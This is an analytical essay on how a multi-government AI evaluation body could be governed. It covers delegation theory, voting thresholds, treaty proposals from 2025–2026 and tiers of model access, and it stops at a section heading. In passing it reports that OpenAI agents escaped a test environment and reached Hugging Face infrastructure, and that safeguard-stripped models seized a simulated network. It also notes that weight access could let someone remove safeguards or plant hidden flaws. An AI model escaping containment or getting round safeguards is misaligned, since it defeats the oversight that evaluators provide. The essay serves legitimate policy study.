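# Governing an international AI evaluation body that answers to several governments

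## What a shared AI evaluator is and where the proposals stand

A shared AI evaluator is a body that tests artificial intelligence models on behalf of several governments and answers to them. It would mainly test frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some countries already have national institutes, government bodies that do this work for one country alone, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As of December 2026, no treaty has set up a shared evaluator.

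The case for a shared evaluator starts from an imbalance. A few firms, most of them in the US and China, build frontier models that affect people everywhere. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in an interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the risks cross borders while the capacity to assess them "remains deeply uneven". HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Gill has also cited a World Bank count of teams that respond to computer security incidents, with 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. These teams do not test models, so the count is a rough proxy at best for the capacity to assess AI, but a country without security experts probably lacks AI evaluators too.

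### One evaluation from request to decision

Suppose that a dozen governments share an evaluator, and that a company in one of those countries is about to release a new model. (The case is invented.)

The governments begin with a request. It should contain a question that testers can turn into tasks and score by counting successes, such as "Can the model break into an ordinary company network without an expert's help?" "Is it safe?" is too vague to test. The request also has to set a deadline and specify who may read the answer.

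Next, the evaluator needs access to the model. The developer owns the model and can usually refuse, unless the law of its home government (the government of the country where it is based) requires it to cooperate. Access before public release, called pre-deployment access, is the most valuable, because a government that learns of a danger after release can only limit the damage. The depth of access also matters. Testers with an ordinary account use the model with its safeguards on, while testers who can turn the safeguards off can see what the model would do for someone who had found a way around them.

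The testers then run their tasks many times in a closed computer environment and compare the results with those of earlier models or skilled people. The environment has to stay closed. OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation in July 2026 its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, escaped the test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes this and several similar cases, all of which happened in testing before any customer had the system.

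Finally, the evaluator writes a report, probably in two versions, a full one for the governments and a shorter public one that leaves out anything an attacker could use. The evaluator's work ends there, and each government decides under its own law what to do. Governments with the same report could respond differently, by delaying the release, warning the banks, asking for a further test, or doing nothing.

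### The vocabulary of delegation

Economists and political scientists call a party that delegates a task a principal, and the party that carries it out an agent. For example, if six households own a building together and hire a surveyor to inspect the roof, the households are the principals and the surveyor is the agent. If the households meet, vote and send the surveyor one letter of instruction, they act as a collective principal, which means they must agree among themselves first. If each household instead gives the surveyor its own instructions and pays its own part of the fee, the arrangement is called common agency, and the surveyor has six bosses who may want different things.

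None of the six can climb up to check the roof, so the surveyor could inspect it from the street with binoculars, bill them for the climb and very likely get away with it. This room to depart from the principals' wishes without correction is called agency slack. The family on the ground floor may also decide not to pay, reasoning that the other five will mend the roof anyway. This is free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit of a shared effort while leaving its cost to others.

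Most of the difficulties governments face in sharing an evaluator also arise when households share a surveyor. The two ways of giving instructions can also coexist. A council of members might vote on a yearly programme while some members pay separately for their own tests. Unlike the roof, which the households own, the model belongs to a private company that is neither a principal nor the agent, so the evaluator needs something from a party that did not hire it.

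### Testing, verifying and setting standards

People who call for an international AI body often have different jobs in mind for it. It could test what models can do, verify whether states have kept an agreement, or set standards for what developers or governments should do in future, such as which tests a model should pass before release.

Testing models and verifying agreements can be entirely separate jobs. If a treaty limited the computing power anyone could use to train a model, inspectors could verify compliance by counting chips and visiting data centres, without testing any models. Verification requires some kind of agreement, but testing doesn't. A test may show that a model can help design a weapon even if no state has made any commitments.

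*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by eleven researchers from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, is the usual starting point for sorting out these jobs. It lists eight functions that an international institution might perform. Four concern research and access to technology, and four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, helping others to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computer chips. The paper includes testing under two of these functions instead of listing it separately. Safety research includes evaluating the dangerous characteristics of AI systems, and compliance monitoring includes audits, evaluations and issuing certificates. The same test can serve either purpose, which is a good part of why the two are so easy to confuse.

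Ho and his co-authors then grouped the functions into four imagined institutions, each with relatives in the real world:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, support their use and "possibly" monitor compliance. Its relatives are the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material to peaceful uses.
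- A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, on the pattern of Gavi, the vaccine partnership.
- An AI Safety Project would gather researchers and computing power in one place, as CERN does for particle physics.

A shared evaluator falls between two of these. It would need the Safety Project's technical staff and model access as well as the Governance Organization's ties to governments, and it would face the problems of both. Ho and colleagues expected the Safety Project to struggle to get access to models, and the Governance Organization to struggle to attract members and keep its standards up to date. They also thought adequate monitoring would be very difficult across major geopolitical divides, though perhaps feasible for smaller rivalries.

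The paper offers a classification, with no evidence that any of the four would work, and it leaves open whether the roles should go to new bodies or existing ones. It also dates from when the British government's first AI taskforce was still a proposal. But the distinctions have held up well, and the politics of 2026 would be easier to follow if more people used them.

### What exists: national institutes and a network

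The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. In announcing the change, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology described the network's purpose as shared scientific understanding and common approaches to measuring what advanced AI can do. The department said members had previously exchanged knowledge so that countries could align on best practice.

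That is useful work, but it does not give governments a body they can instruct. A body with a mandate has a founding text that assigns it tasks, and normally has staff, a budget and somebody it reports to. It can write to a company in its own name. The British announcement mentions none of this for the International Network, and coordinating it means "helping shape" what others do. If Kenya wanted a new model tested, it could ask the British or Singaporean institute for help, but that institute would be working on its own government's instructions and money. Members have run joint testing exercises under the same arrangement.

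Pairs of governments have gone further by themselves. *Great Britain: UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a partnership that the UK and Canada renewed in October 2026. They plan to exchange evaluation methods regularly and to send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance to which both belong. They will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The two governments have decades of shared intelligence work and are still only exploring coordinated evaluations, which suggests that a common evaluator for ten or thirty governments is a long way off.

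### The Call for Control and the idea of a new institution

The summer's incidents pushed AI up the diplomatic agenda. By Gill's count, 135 countries mentioned it in their speeches to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with about 50 the year before and three in 2017. On 21 September, alongside the Assembly, Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president Alexander Stubb launched the most direct appeal so far for a new institution, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

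Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can draw on "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to consider founding an international body that could write standards, make verification possible and convene states when models pass certain capability thresholds.

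Testing is part of the first two demands but not the third. The institution the signatories imagine would set standards and enable verification, but it may or may not test models. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it to the IAEA, which also suggests a focus on checking on states. A shared evaluator would be one way to meet the second demand, but the text leaves the choice open.

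The Call leaves nearly everything else open too. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that it creates no agency, no binding rule and no global testing regime, and that it does not specify which thresholds would count. It is more informative as a measure of support. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the start, and by about 20 November Gill counted 32 states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an institution on the day of the launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

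Two other proposals followed within weeks. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which would look to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and, separately, to the IAEA for verification. He proposed starting more modestly, with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and incident reports. Biometric Update reports that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in favour of opening negotiations. Nobody has yet settled whether countries would have to recognise each other's evaluations, or whether an international body would have any enforcement power.

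The second proposal came from about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in an open letter of 13 October. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). They also wanted independent oversight of the models. The same article reports some resistance. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considered the bloc's AI Act sufficient against rogue systems, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures.

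### The Paris Declaration and national oversight

France took a different route on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together and asked both to sign a declaration. The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains more about evaluation than the Call does but creates no new institution. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods. They agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. For the international part of this work, they look to existing networks and name the International Network.

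Authority remains with national governments. Companies are to meet safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Her British counterpart, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and planned to put AI near the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027.

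On access, the developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing practices and arrangements. A company that lets outsiders see very little today could continue to do so without obviously breaking that promise. The Declaration is also voluntary. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the Declaration's content but told reporters that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

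The first lists of signatories overlap less than one might expect. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports who was missing from the Call's list, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports who was missing from the Paris list.

| | Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 |
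|---|---|---|
| Governments at launch | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies at launch | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
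| Notable absences at launch | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | US, China; Google and Meta |

The Paris column follows the Dutch government's list. Canada's announcement on the same day listed six governments and ten companies. By 23 November, Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

Five of the International Network's ten members backed the Call at launch: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission's president. France, Japan and the UK did not, but later signed in Paris. All three may simply have preferred the Paris text because it leaves their own authorities in charge, though the UK and France also had their own initiatives to promote. South Korea and the US were on neither list of backers.

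### The Barbados summit

Two weeks after Paris, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. On 23 November, Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing and the independent evaluation of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

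The organisers were careful to promise less than a shared evaluator, though the framework sounds close to one. Gill had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres spoke in his opening speech of comparable assessments and of helping countries to test AI in their local contexts, without a single model for all. On that reading, the tests would remain national and the results would become easier to compare.

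Funding is also missing. Guterres has proposed a fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, with an initial target of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that the hosts' closing statement names no donors. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to carry the call forward. The next dates on the UN calendar were an informal session of the General Assembly on 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

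### The United States and China

The US government objects to international control of AI. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejects any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). In its earlier AI Action Plan, the administration had already complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or come under the influence of Chinese companies, though it supported cooperation among like-minded nations (quoted in Transformer, September 2025, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*). At home, the White House has preferred a voluntary accord with six large companies, which has no formal means of enforcement.

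American officials still take part. The US was a founding member of the International Network, and its Treasury Secretary attended the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). In October the administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving British testers early access to models. The American refusal seems to cover binding rules and supranational control, but to leave some room for technical cooperation that Washington can stop at any time.

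This may matter more for a shared evaluator than the number of signatures on any text, because several of the developers whose models it would most want to test are based in the US. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI promised in Paris to support independent evaluation, but the US government made no such promise. Other governments could try to use their markets as leverage. Macron suggested in Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they may sell, but no government has yet committed to such a condition.

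China's position is harder to read. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, it signed the statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, which the US and the UK declined to sign, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). It was absent from the first lists of both the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. Senior Chinese scientists have signed appeals for international red lines, and the organisers in Barbados expected Chinese experts to attend, but neither commits Beijing to anything. After the summit, Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either capital. The two governments have been readier to talk to each other. Senior officials met on 20 September and pledged further discussions on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

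## How several governments instruct one evaluator

Governments with different priorities would still disagree after founding a shared evaluator. One might want every new model tested for whether it could help someone build biological weapons, another might worry mainly about cyberattacks, and a third might not want to delay its own companies. The governments would have to set out in the founding text who may give the evaluator orders, how many governments must back an order, and what happens when they can't agree. No shared AI evaluator exists to learn from, so the best guides are formal models and the record of international bodies in other fields.

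### One order or several

When governments act as a collective principal, they must settle their conflicts before they instruct the evaluator. If they fail to agree, the evaluator continues under its existing instructions. Under common agency, each government deals with the evaluator separately, so the evaluator has to handle the conflicts between them.

Suppose an evaluator has staff for only one large test this spring. Government A offers 5 million euros for a cyber test, while Governments B and C offer 3 million and 1 million for a biology test. If the three vote on a board, they choose the biology test by two to one. If each makes its own offer, the evaluator runs the cyber test because 5 million is more than the combined 4 million for biology. Separate offers reflect how much each government cares and how much it can afford, while a vote with equal weights reflects neither. Governments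 could also influence the evaluator's choice by offering access to a classified laboratory or lending good engineers.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston worked out the general case in *Common Agency* (1986). In their model, each principal sets its own rewards for different results, taking the other principals' rewards as given. In the simplest version, the agent picks the action a that maximises its expected total payment, t₁(x) + … + tₙ(x), minus its own cost, c(a), where x is the result and t₁ to tₙ are the principals' payments.

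Bernheim and Whinston proved that the principals together pay the agent no more than its chosen action requires. But that action may well not be the best one overall. The agent chooses the best action only if the principals, by cooperating, could have obtained it at the same cost as if they could observe the agent's work. That condition usually fails when the principals can't see the agent's effort and the agent dislikes risk. This probably describes a testing body, since its work is highly technical and it has a reputation to lose, so governments that instruct it separately should expect some distortion in what it tests.

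The political scientists Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney applied the same vocabulary to international bodies in *Delegation to International Organizations* (2003), which studied governments' attempts to make the World Bank take more account of the environment. They argued that a collective principal controls its agent well when its members want similar things. When the members disagree, they can't assemble the votes for a new instruction, so the staff gain freedom.

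*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, by Darren Hawkins, David Lake and colleagues (2006), divides agency slack into shirking and slippage. An agent shirks if it does less work than its principals want, as an evaluator would if it reran last year's tests because they were easy. An agent slips if it pursues a policy of its own, as an evaluator would if its staff thought a company was reckless and issued a warning earlier than the board had ordered.

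A board can deadlock, and staff can drift far from what the governments want before enough of them agree to correct it. If each government gives its own orders, any of them can object without the others' permission, but the evaluator can choose which order to obey and tell the other governments it was already committed. A body that combined the two arrangements could have both problems, and tests that rich members paid for separately could slowly displace the common programme.

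### How much room a voting rule leaves

To analyse deadlock, suppose that four governments share an evaluator that scores each model's danger from 0 to 10 and alerts them when a score reaches the reporting threshold. The governments want the threshold set at 2, 4, 6 and 9, and each is named here by its number. Government 2 wants to hear about almost everything, and Government 9 only about emergencies. Of any two thresholds, each government prefers the one closer to its own number. The evaluator sets the threshold, and the governments can then replace it if enough of them vote for another value.

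If changing the threshold requires all four votes, any threshold from 2 to 9 can stay in place. At 7, for example, Government 9 blocks every cut and the other three block every rise. At 3, Government 2 blocks a rise and the others block a cut. The governments all agree to a change only when the threshold is below 2 or above 9, since they all prefer 2 to 1 and 9 to 10.

If three votes are enough to change the threshold, most of those values can be voted out. At a threshold of 3, Governments 4, 6 and 9 all want a higher one and can raise it to 4. At 8, Governments 2, 4 and 6 can outvote Government 9 and lower it to 6. From 4 to 6, no change can get three votes. At 5, for example, Governments 6 and 9 want a higher threshold and Governments 2 and 4 want a lower one, so every motion fails.

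The same reasoning works for any number of governments. If n governments are numbered in order of the value they want, from lowest to highest, and a change requires q votes, where q is more than half of n, then a value survives when fewer than q governments want it higher and fewer than q want it lower. The surviving values therefore run from the one that government n − q + 1 wants to the one that government q wants. With four governments and three votes required, the range is from 4 to 6, the values that the second and third governments want.

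The length of the range measures the agency slack that the rule permits, which is seven points under unanimity and two when three votes suffice. How much of that slack the evaluator uses depends on what its staff want. Staff who prefer 8 can choose 8 under unanimity but must settle for 6 under the three-vote rule. Staff who prefer 5 will choose 5 under either rule, so an outsider could not tell whether the governments control them or just happen to like their choice.

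Vetoes and weighted votes also change the range. In the last two rows of the table, Government 9 holds 40 of 100 votes and the others hold 20 each.

| Votes needed to change the threshold | Values the evaluator can hold |
|---|---|
| All four governments | 2 to 9 |
| Any three governments | 4 to 6 |
| Three governments, including Government 9 | 4 to 9 |
| 60 of 100 weighted votes | 6 only |
| 70 of 100 weighted votes | 4 to 9 |

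The veto protects an evaluator that leans toward Government 9's position, because staff who prefer a threshold of 8 can now keep it even when three of the four governments object, though Government 9 still does not get the threshold it wants. If a change needs 70 weighted votes, Government 9 has the same protection even if the rules give it no veto, because the other three governments have only 60 votes between them.

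The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, also answers to several governments. Copelovitch (2008), in *Master or Servant?*, notes that the US held about 17% of the votes, while some decisions needed as much as 85%. The US could therefore block an amendment to the IMF's founding articles by itself. It could not formally block a loan, which needed only a simple majority.

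The arithmetic assumes that the governments notice what the evaluator has done and that they vote on one number at a time. If they also had to decide which companies to test first, governments at opposite ends could trade a vote on one question for a vote on the other, and the range would no longer hold.

### What happens when nobody can agree

The evaluator in the example can set the threshold itself, which is a large advantage. If only the board could set it, a deadlock would leave the last agreed figure in place. If the board also had to agree unanimously, a threshold chosen in the founding year could stay in force even after the models had changed substantially.

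The default, meaning what happens when a vote fails, can matter as much as the size of the majority required. Suppose that two of the four governments want to test a new model and two do not. If three votes are needed to start a test, it does not take place, but if three votes are needed to stop it, it goes ahead.

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the burden on governments that want to stop an inspection. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site on the other's territory. Under Article IX, the Convention's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to block the inspection. To do so, three quarters of all its members must decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state takes part in the decision.

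Blocking the inspection takes three quarters of the 41 members, or 31 votes, so it goes ahead if 11 members don't vote against it. If the Convention had required three quarters to approve an inspection, the same 11 could have prevented it by not voting for it.

Nobody knows how well this default would work against a powerful member, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating. Governments may also have avoided requesting inspections for fear of facing one themselves.

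*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. All four writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it, but requires the consensus of its own Executive Council before an inspection can begin. That Council's first members would be the US and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres, whereas the Convention excludes the suspected state from the vote. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries gather evidence independently.

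For AI testing, a default closer to the Convention's seems better to me than one that waits for consensus, 

because a company's release date will not wait for a board. The evaluator could test every model above an agreed level of capability unless three quarters of its members objected within a week. Governments might abuse such a rule to hold up a rival's product. The Convention deals with that risk through its exception for abusive requests, while Scher and colleagues cap challenge inspections at 20 a year on any one party's territory.

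### Mandate, seats, director and staff

A mandate to "test models for risks to security" would leave the staff to decide what counts as a risk. A fixed list of tests would give them less discretion, but the board would have to amend the list whenever new models made it outdated. The treaty could instead state the purpose and put the tests in an annex that governments can change more easily than the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention has a less demanding procedure for technical changes than for amendments.

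The allocation of board seats determines which governments' disagreements count. In the period that Copelovitch studied, the IMF had 24 executive directors. The five largest shareholders each had their own seat and together held 39% of the votes, while most other members shared a director. A government that shares a director has to persuade the others in its group before its view reaches the board.

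Copelovitch warned that spreading the IMF's votes more evenly would probably give its staff more slack, because the governments with real influence would then disagree more. He inferred this from his model and did not observe such a reform. The four-government example suggests that the effect depends on who joins and on the voting rule. If a fifth government wanted a threshold of 5 and changes needed a simple majority, 5 would be the only threshold the governments would not vote to change. If it wanted 10 and changes needed unanimity, any threshold from 2 to 10 would stand.

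Most instructions pass through the director, so the rules for hiring and firing the director matter a great deal. If one government can block an appointment, the members may settle for someone inoffensive or leave the post empty. The director will listen most to any government that can force a dismissal on its own. A renewable term gives the director a reason to court votes as it runs out. A single long term removes that reason, but it means a poor director stays longer.

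Removal rules can let fewer than half of the governments present dismiss the head of an international body. In 2002, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, in mid-term by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, which did not count. The International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful.

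Staff nationality raises a similar problem of loyalty. The IAEA's Statute requires its director general to recruit for competence first, with due regard to geography and members' contributions, and forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency. A shared AI evaluator would find this hard to copy, because a few countries have most of the people who can do the work. It might have to borrow testers from national institutes. A tester who expects to return to an institute in London or Tokyo in two years has reason to please that institute as well as the evaluator, which creates a common agency problem even if the board's rules prohibit outside instructions.

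### The IAEA Board and a council of two

Supporters of an international AI body often point to the IAEA. Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the formal designs of the two bodies have little in common.

| | IAEA Board of Governors | Executive Council in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 35 governments: 13 that the outgoing Board designates, mainly for their nuclear technology, and 22 that the General Conference of all members elects | The US and China at first, with room for others |
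| Decisions | One vote each; a simple majority of those voting on most questions, two thirds on the budget | Consensus |
| Head of staff | The Board appoints a director general for four years, with the General Conference's approval | The Council appoints a director-general for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her |
| Role of other members | They vote in the General Conference and can stand for election to the Board | They may join debates if the Council invites them, and may suggest amendments |

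The IAEA Board can act over some members' objections. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Under a consensus rule, any one of the three opposing members could have blocked the referral.

In the draft, the staff work in a Coalition Technical Body, and any member of the Council can veto that body's decisions. In the threshold example, the unanimity requirement favoured the evaluator because the evaluator acted first. Here a single veto can undo the staff's decision, so a deadlock leaves the treaty's original limits in place.

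The director-general has one way around a deadlock. If waiting would pose a security risk, he or she can immediately change the limits on computing power or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. That seems a sensible compromise for a fast-moving technology, although Article III does not specify whether the director-general could reissue the same change after it lapses.

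The technical body could also require evaluations of any model that a company had trained within the treaty's limits. Its own officials would run them, mainly to learn whether the limits needed revision. This is one of the more detailed designs for a shared evaluator with treaty powers, though testing is a small part of a plan to stop superintelligence. The US and China would instruct the body jointly, and each would receive everything it learned and run its own checks in parallel.

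The other parties would have little say. An amendment would take effect once the Council's members agreed on it, and the Council could ignore everyone else's suggestions. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond quickly and reflects where power over AI lies. They also accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that other governments would accept such terms. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. According to one of them, the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, failed because the Soviet Union suspected it would cement US dominance, and rivals would probably reject any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead.

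The IAEA Board would also be a hard model to apply to AI. Critics whom Hatz cites point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and owes much of its development to private actors. A rule that gives seats to the most technically advanced states works best when the ranking is stable and the states own the technology. In AI, the ranking could change between board meetings, and companies own most of the technology.

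### Evidence from the IMF and the WHO

In the models, divisions among governments change what their agent does, and some of the best data on whether this happens come from the IMF. Copelovitch examined 197 loans to 47 middle-income countries between 1984 and 2003, treating the five largest shareholders (the US, the UK, Germany, Japan and France) as the IMF's principal. These governments are a collective principal because they act through one board, though he calls the arrangement common agency.

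For each loan, he measured how strong the five governments' interests in the borrower were and how unevenly those interests were spread. He measured financial interests by how much each country's banks had lent to the borrower, and political interests by how similarly each country and the borrower voted in the UN General Assembly. He controlled for the borrower's debts, growth and other economic conditions.

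Disagreement among governments could plausibly make a loan larger or smaller. Reluctant governments might agree only to a smaller loan with more conditions. They might also approve a generous loan to a borrower that another government favours, expecting the same courtesy later. Or the staff might take advantage of the disagreement to do what they thought best.

Copelovitch found signs of all three. Loans were smaller when bank lending was unevenly spread among the five, and larger when political ties were unevenly spread. Both effects appeared only where the five together had a fairly strong interest in the borrower. He took the lack of a measurable effect where their interest was weak as a sign that the staff had more freedom in those cases. Divisions among the five had little effect on the number of loan conditions.

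This is decent evidence that divisions matter, but weaker evidence about how they matter. Copelovitch did not firmly predict whether bargaining or vote-trading would dominate, so his theory could fit either result. He also inferred the staff's freedom from the absence of an effect instead of observing it directly, and staff who simply agreed with the governments could produce the same pattern. The measures are open to question too. *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics* (Copelovitch and Powers, 2021) later reconsidered how to measure American influence on IMF lending.

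The IMF's procedure for proposing loans carries over to AI more directly than the statistics do. The board cannot approve a loan until the staff propose one, and it has almost never amended a proposal. The staff therefore hold considerable power, though they have to propose something the board will accept. If an AI evaluator's staff drafted the yearly list of models to test, they would be in much the same position. The governments could bargain over that list as they do over loans, but they would find it harder to bargain over a test score.

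In *International organizations as collective agents*, Graham studied the World Health Organization's (WHO) efforts to improve health systems from 1982 to 2008. She argues that a bureaucracy with separate parts is less faithful to its principals, because they find it harder to choose suitable agents, oversee them and punish bad ones. The WHO's regional directors, for example, need the agreement of committees of governments in their own regions, so they do not owe their posts to headquarters alone. Her research is a single case study, and it does not test whether quarrels among governments have the same effect as divisions inside the agency.

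*Regaining control of errant agents?* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares the WHO in the 1990s with the European Commission during the eurozone crisis in 2015, and finds that governments rein in a wayward agency more easily when it is not fragmented. Central monitoring and credible sanctions, such as budget cuts, also help. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, and both studies cover the WHO, so they are not fully independent. The finding is still a reason for caution about building a shared evaluator by joining existing national institutes. Each institute has its own director and answers to its own ministry, so the combined body would be fragmented from the start.

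## How the evaluator gets access to models and protects secrets

The evaluator needs consent from both the developer and the developer's home government, because the model sits on the company's computers and the company has to obey its own country's law. Without both, the board can learn nothing even if it agrees on exactly what it wants tested. The developer worries about its trade secrets, and the government may worry that the model will reach an enemy.

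### What testers need and what a leak would cost

Access can range from an ordinary account to a full copy of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to map the types of access and the risks of each. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It covers private evaluators, but most of the technical risks would be the same for a body that governments own. The table simplifies its categories.

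| What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interface access: testers send requests and read the answers | What ordinary users can make the model do, and whether its safeguards resist known tricks | A thief with the login could look for ways around the safeguards, or collect enough answers to train an imitation |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | A thief could use the dangerous abilities until the developer closed the account |
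| Internal documents, such as training records and the developer's own test results | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claims | Rivals could copy the methods, and attackers would learn the known weaknesses |
| The weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work | How the model arrives at its answers, and how easily retraining removes its safeguards | A thief could run the model indefinitely and strip out its safeguards |

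An evaluator may need access to more than one version of a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. An evaluator can test how well the safeguards work on Fable, then use Mythos to find out how much harm they prevent.

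The UK's AI Security Institute published a test of the second type on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the institute switched off the safeguards of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and had them attack a simulated company network with strong defences. Both took control of the research systems in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. The newer Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

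A leak of weights is the worst case because nobody can reverse it. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and her co-authors rate permission to change the weights as the riskiest kind of access, since someone could abuse it to plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. They also rate interface access as high risk for one purpose, finding ways around the safeguards, so even an ordinary account needs protection. They call these ratings indicative, which seems fair because the ratings rest partly on hypothetical attacks.

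An evaluator should ask for the least access that answers the board's question and give it up when the test ends. Testers who need to study the weights can often do so on the developer's machines without taking a copy. The founding text should specify the access each test requires. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that people still disagree about what that means.

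### Why the home government has more power

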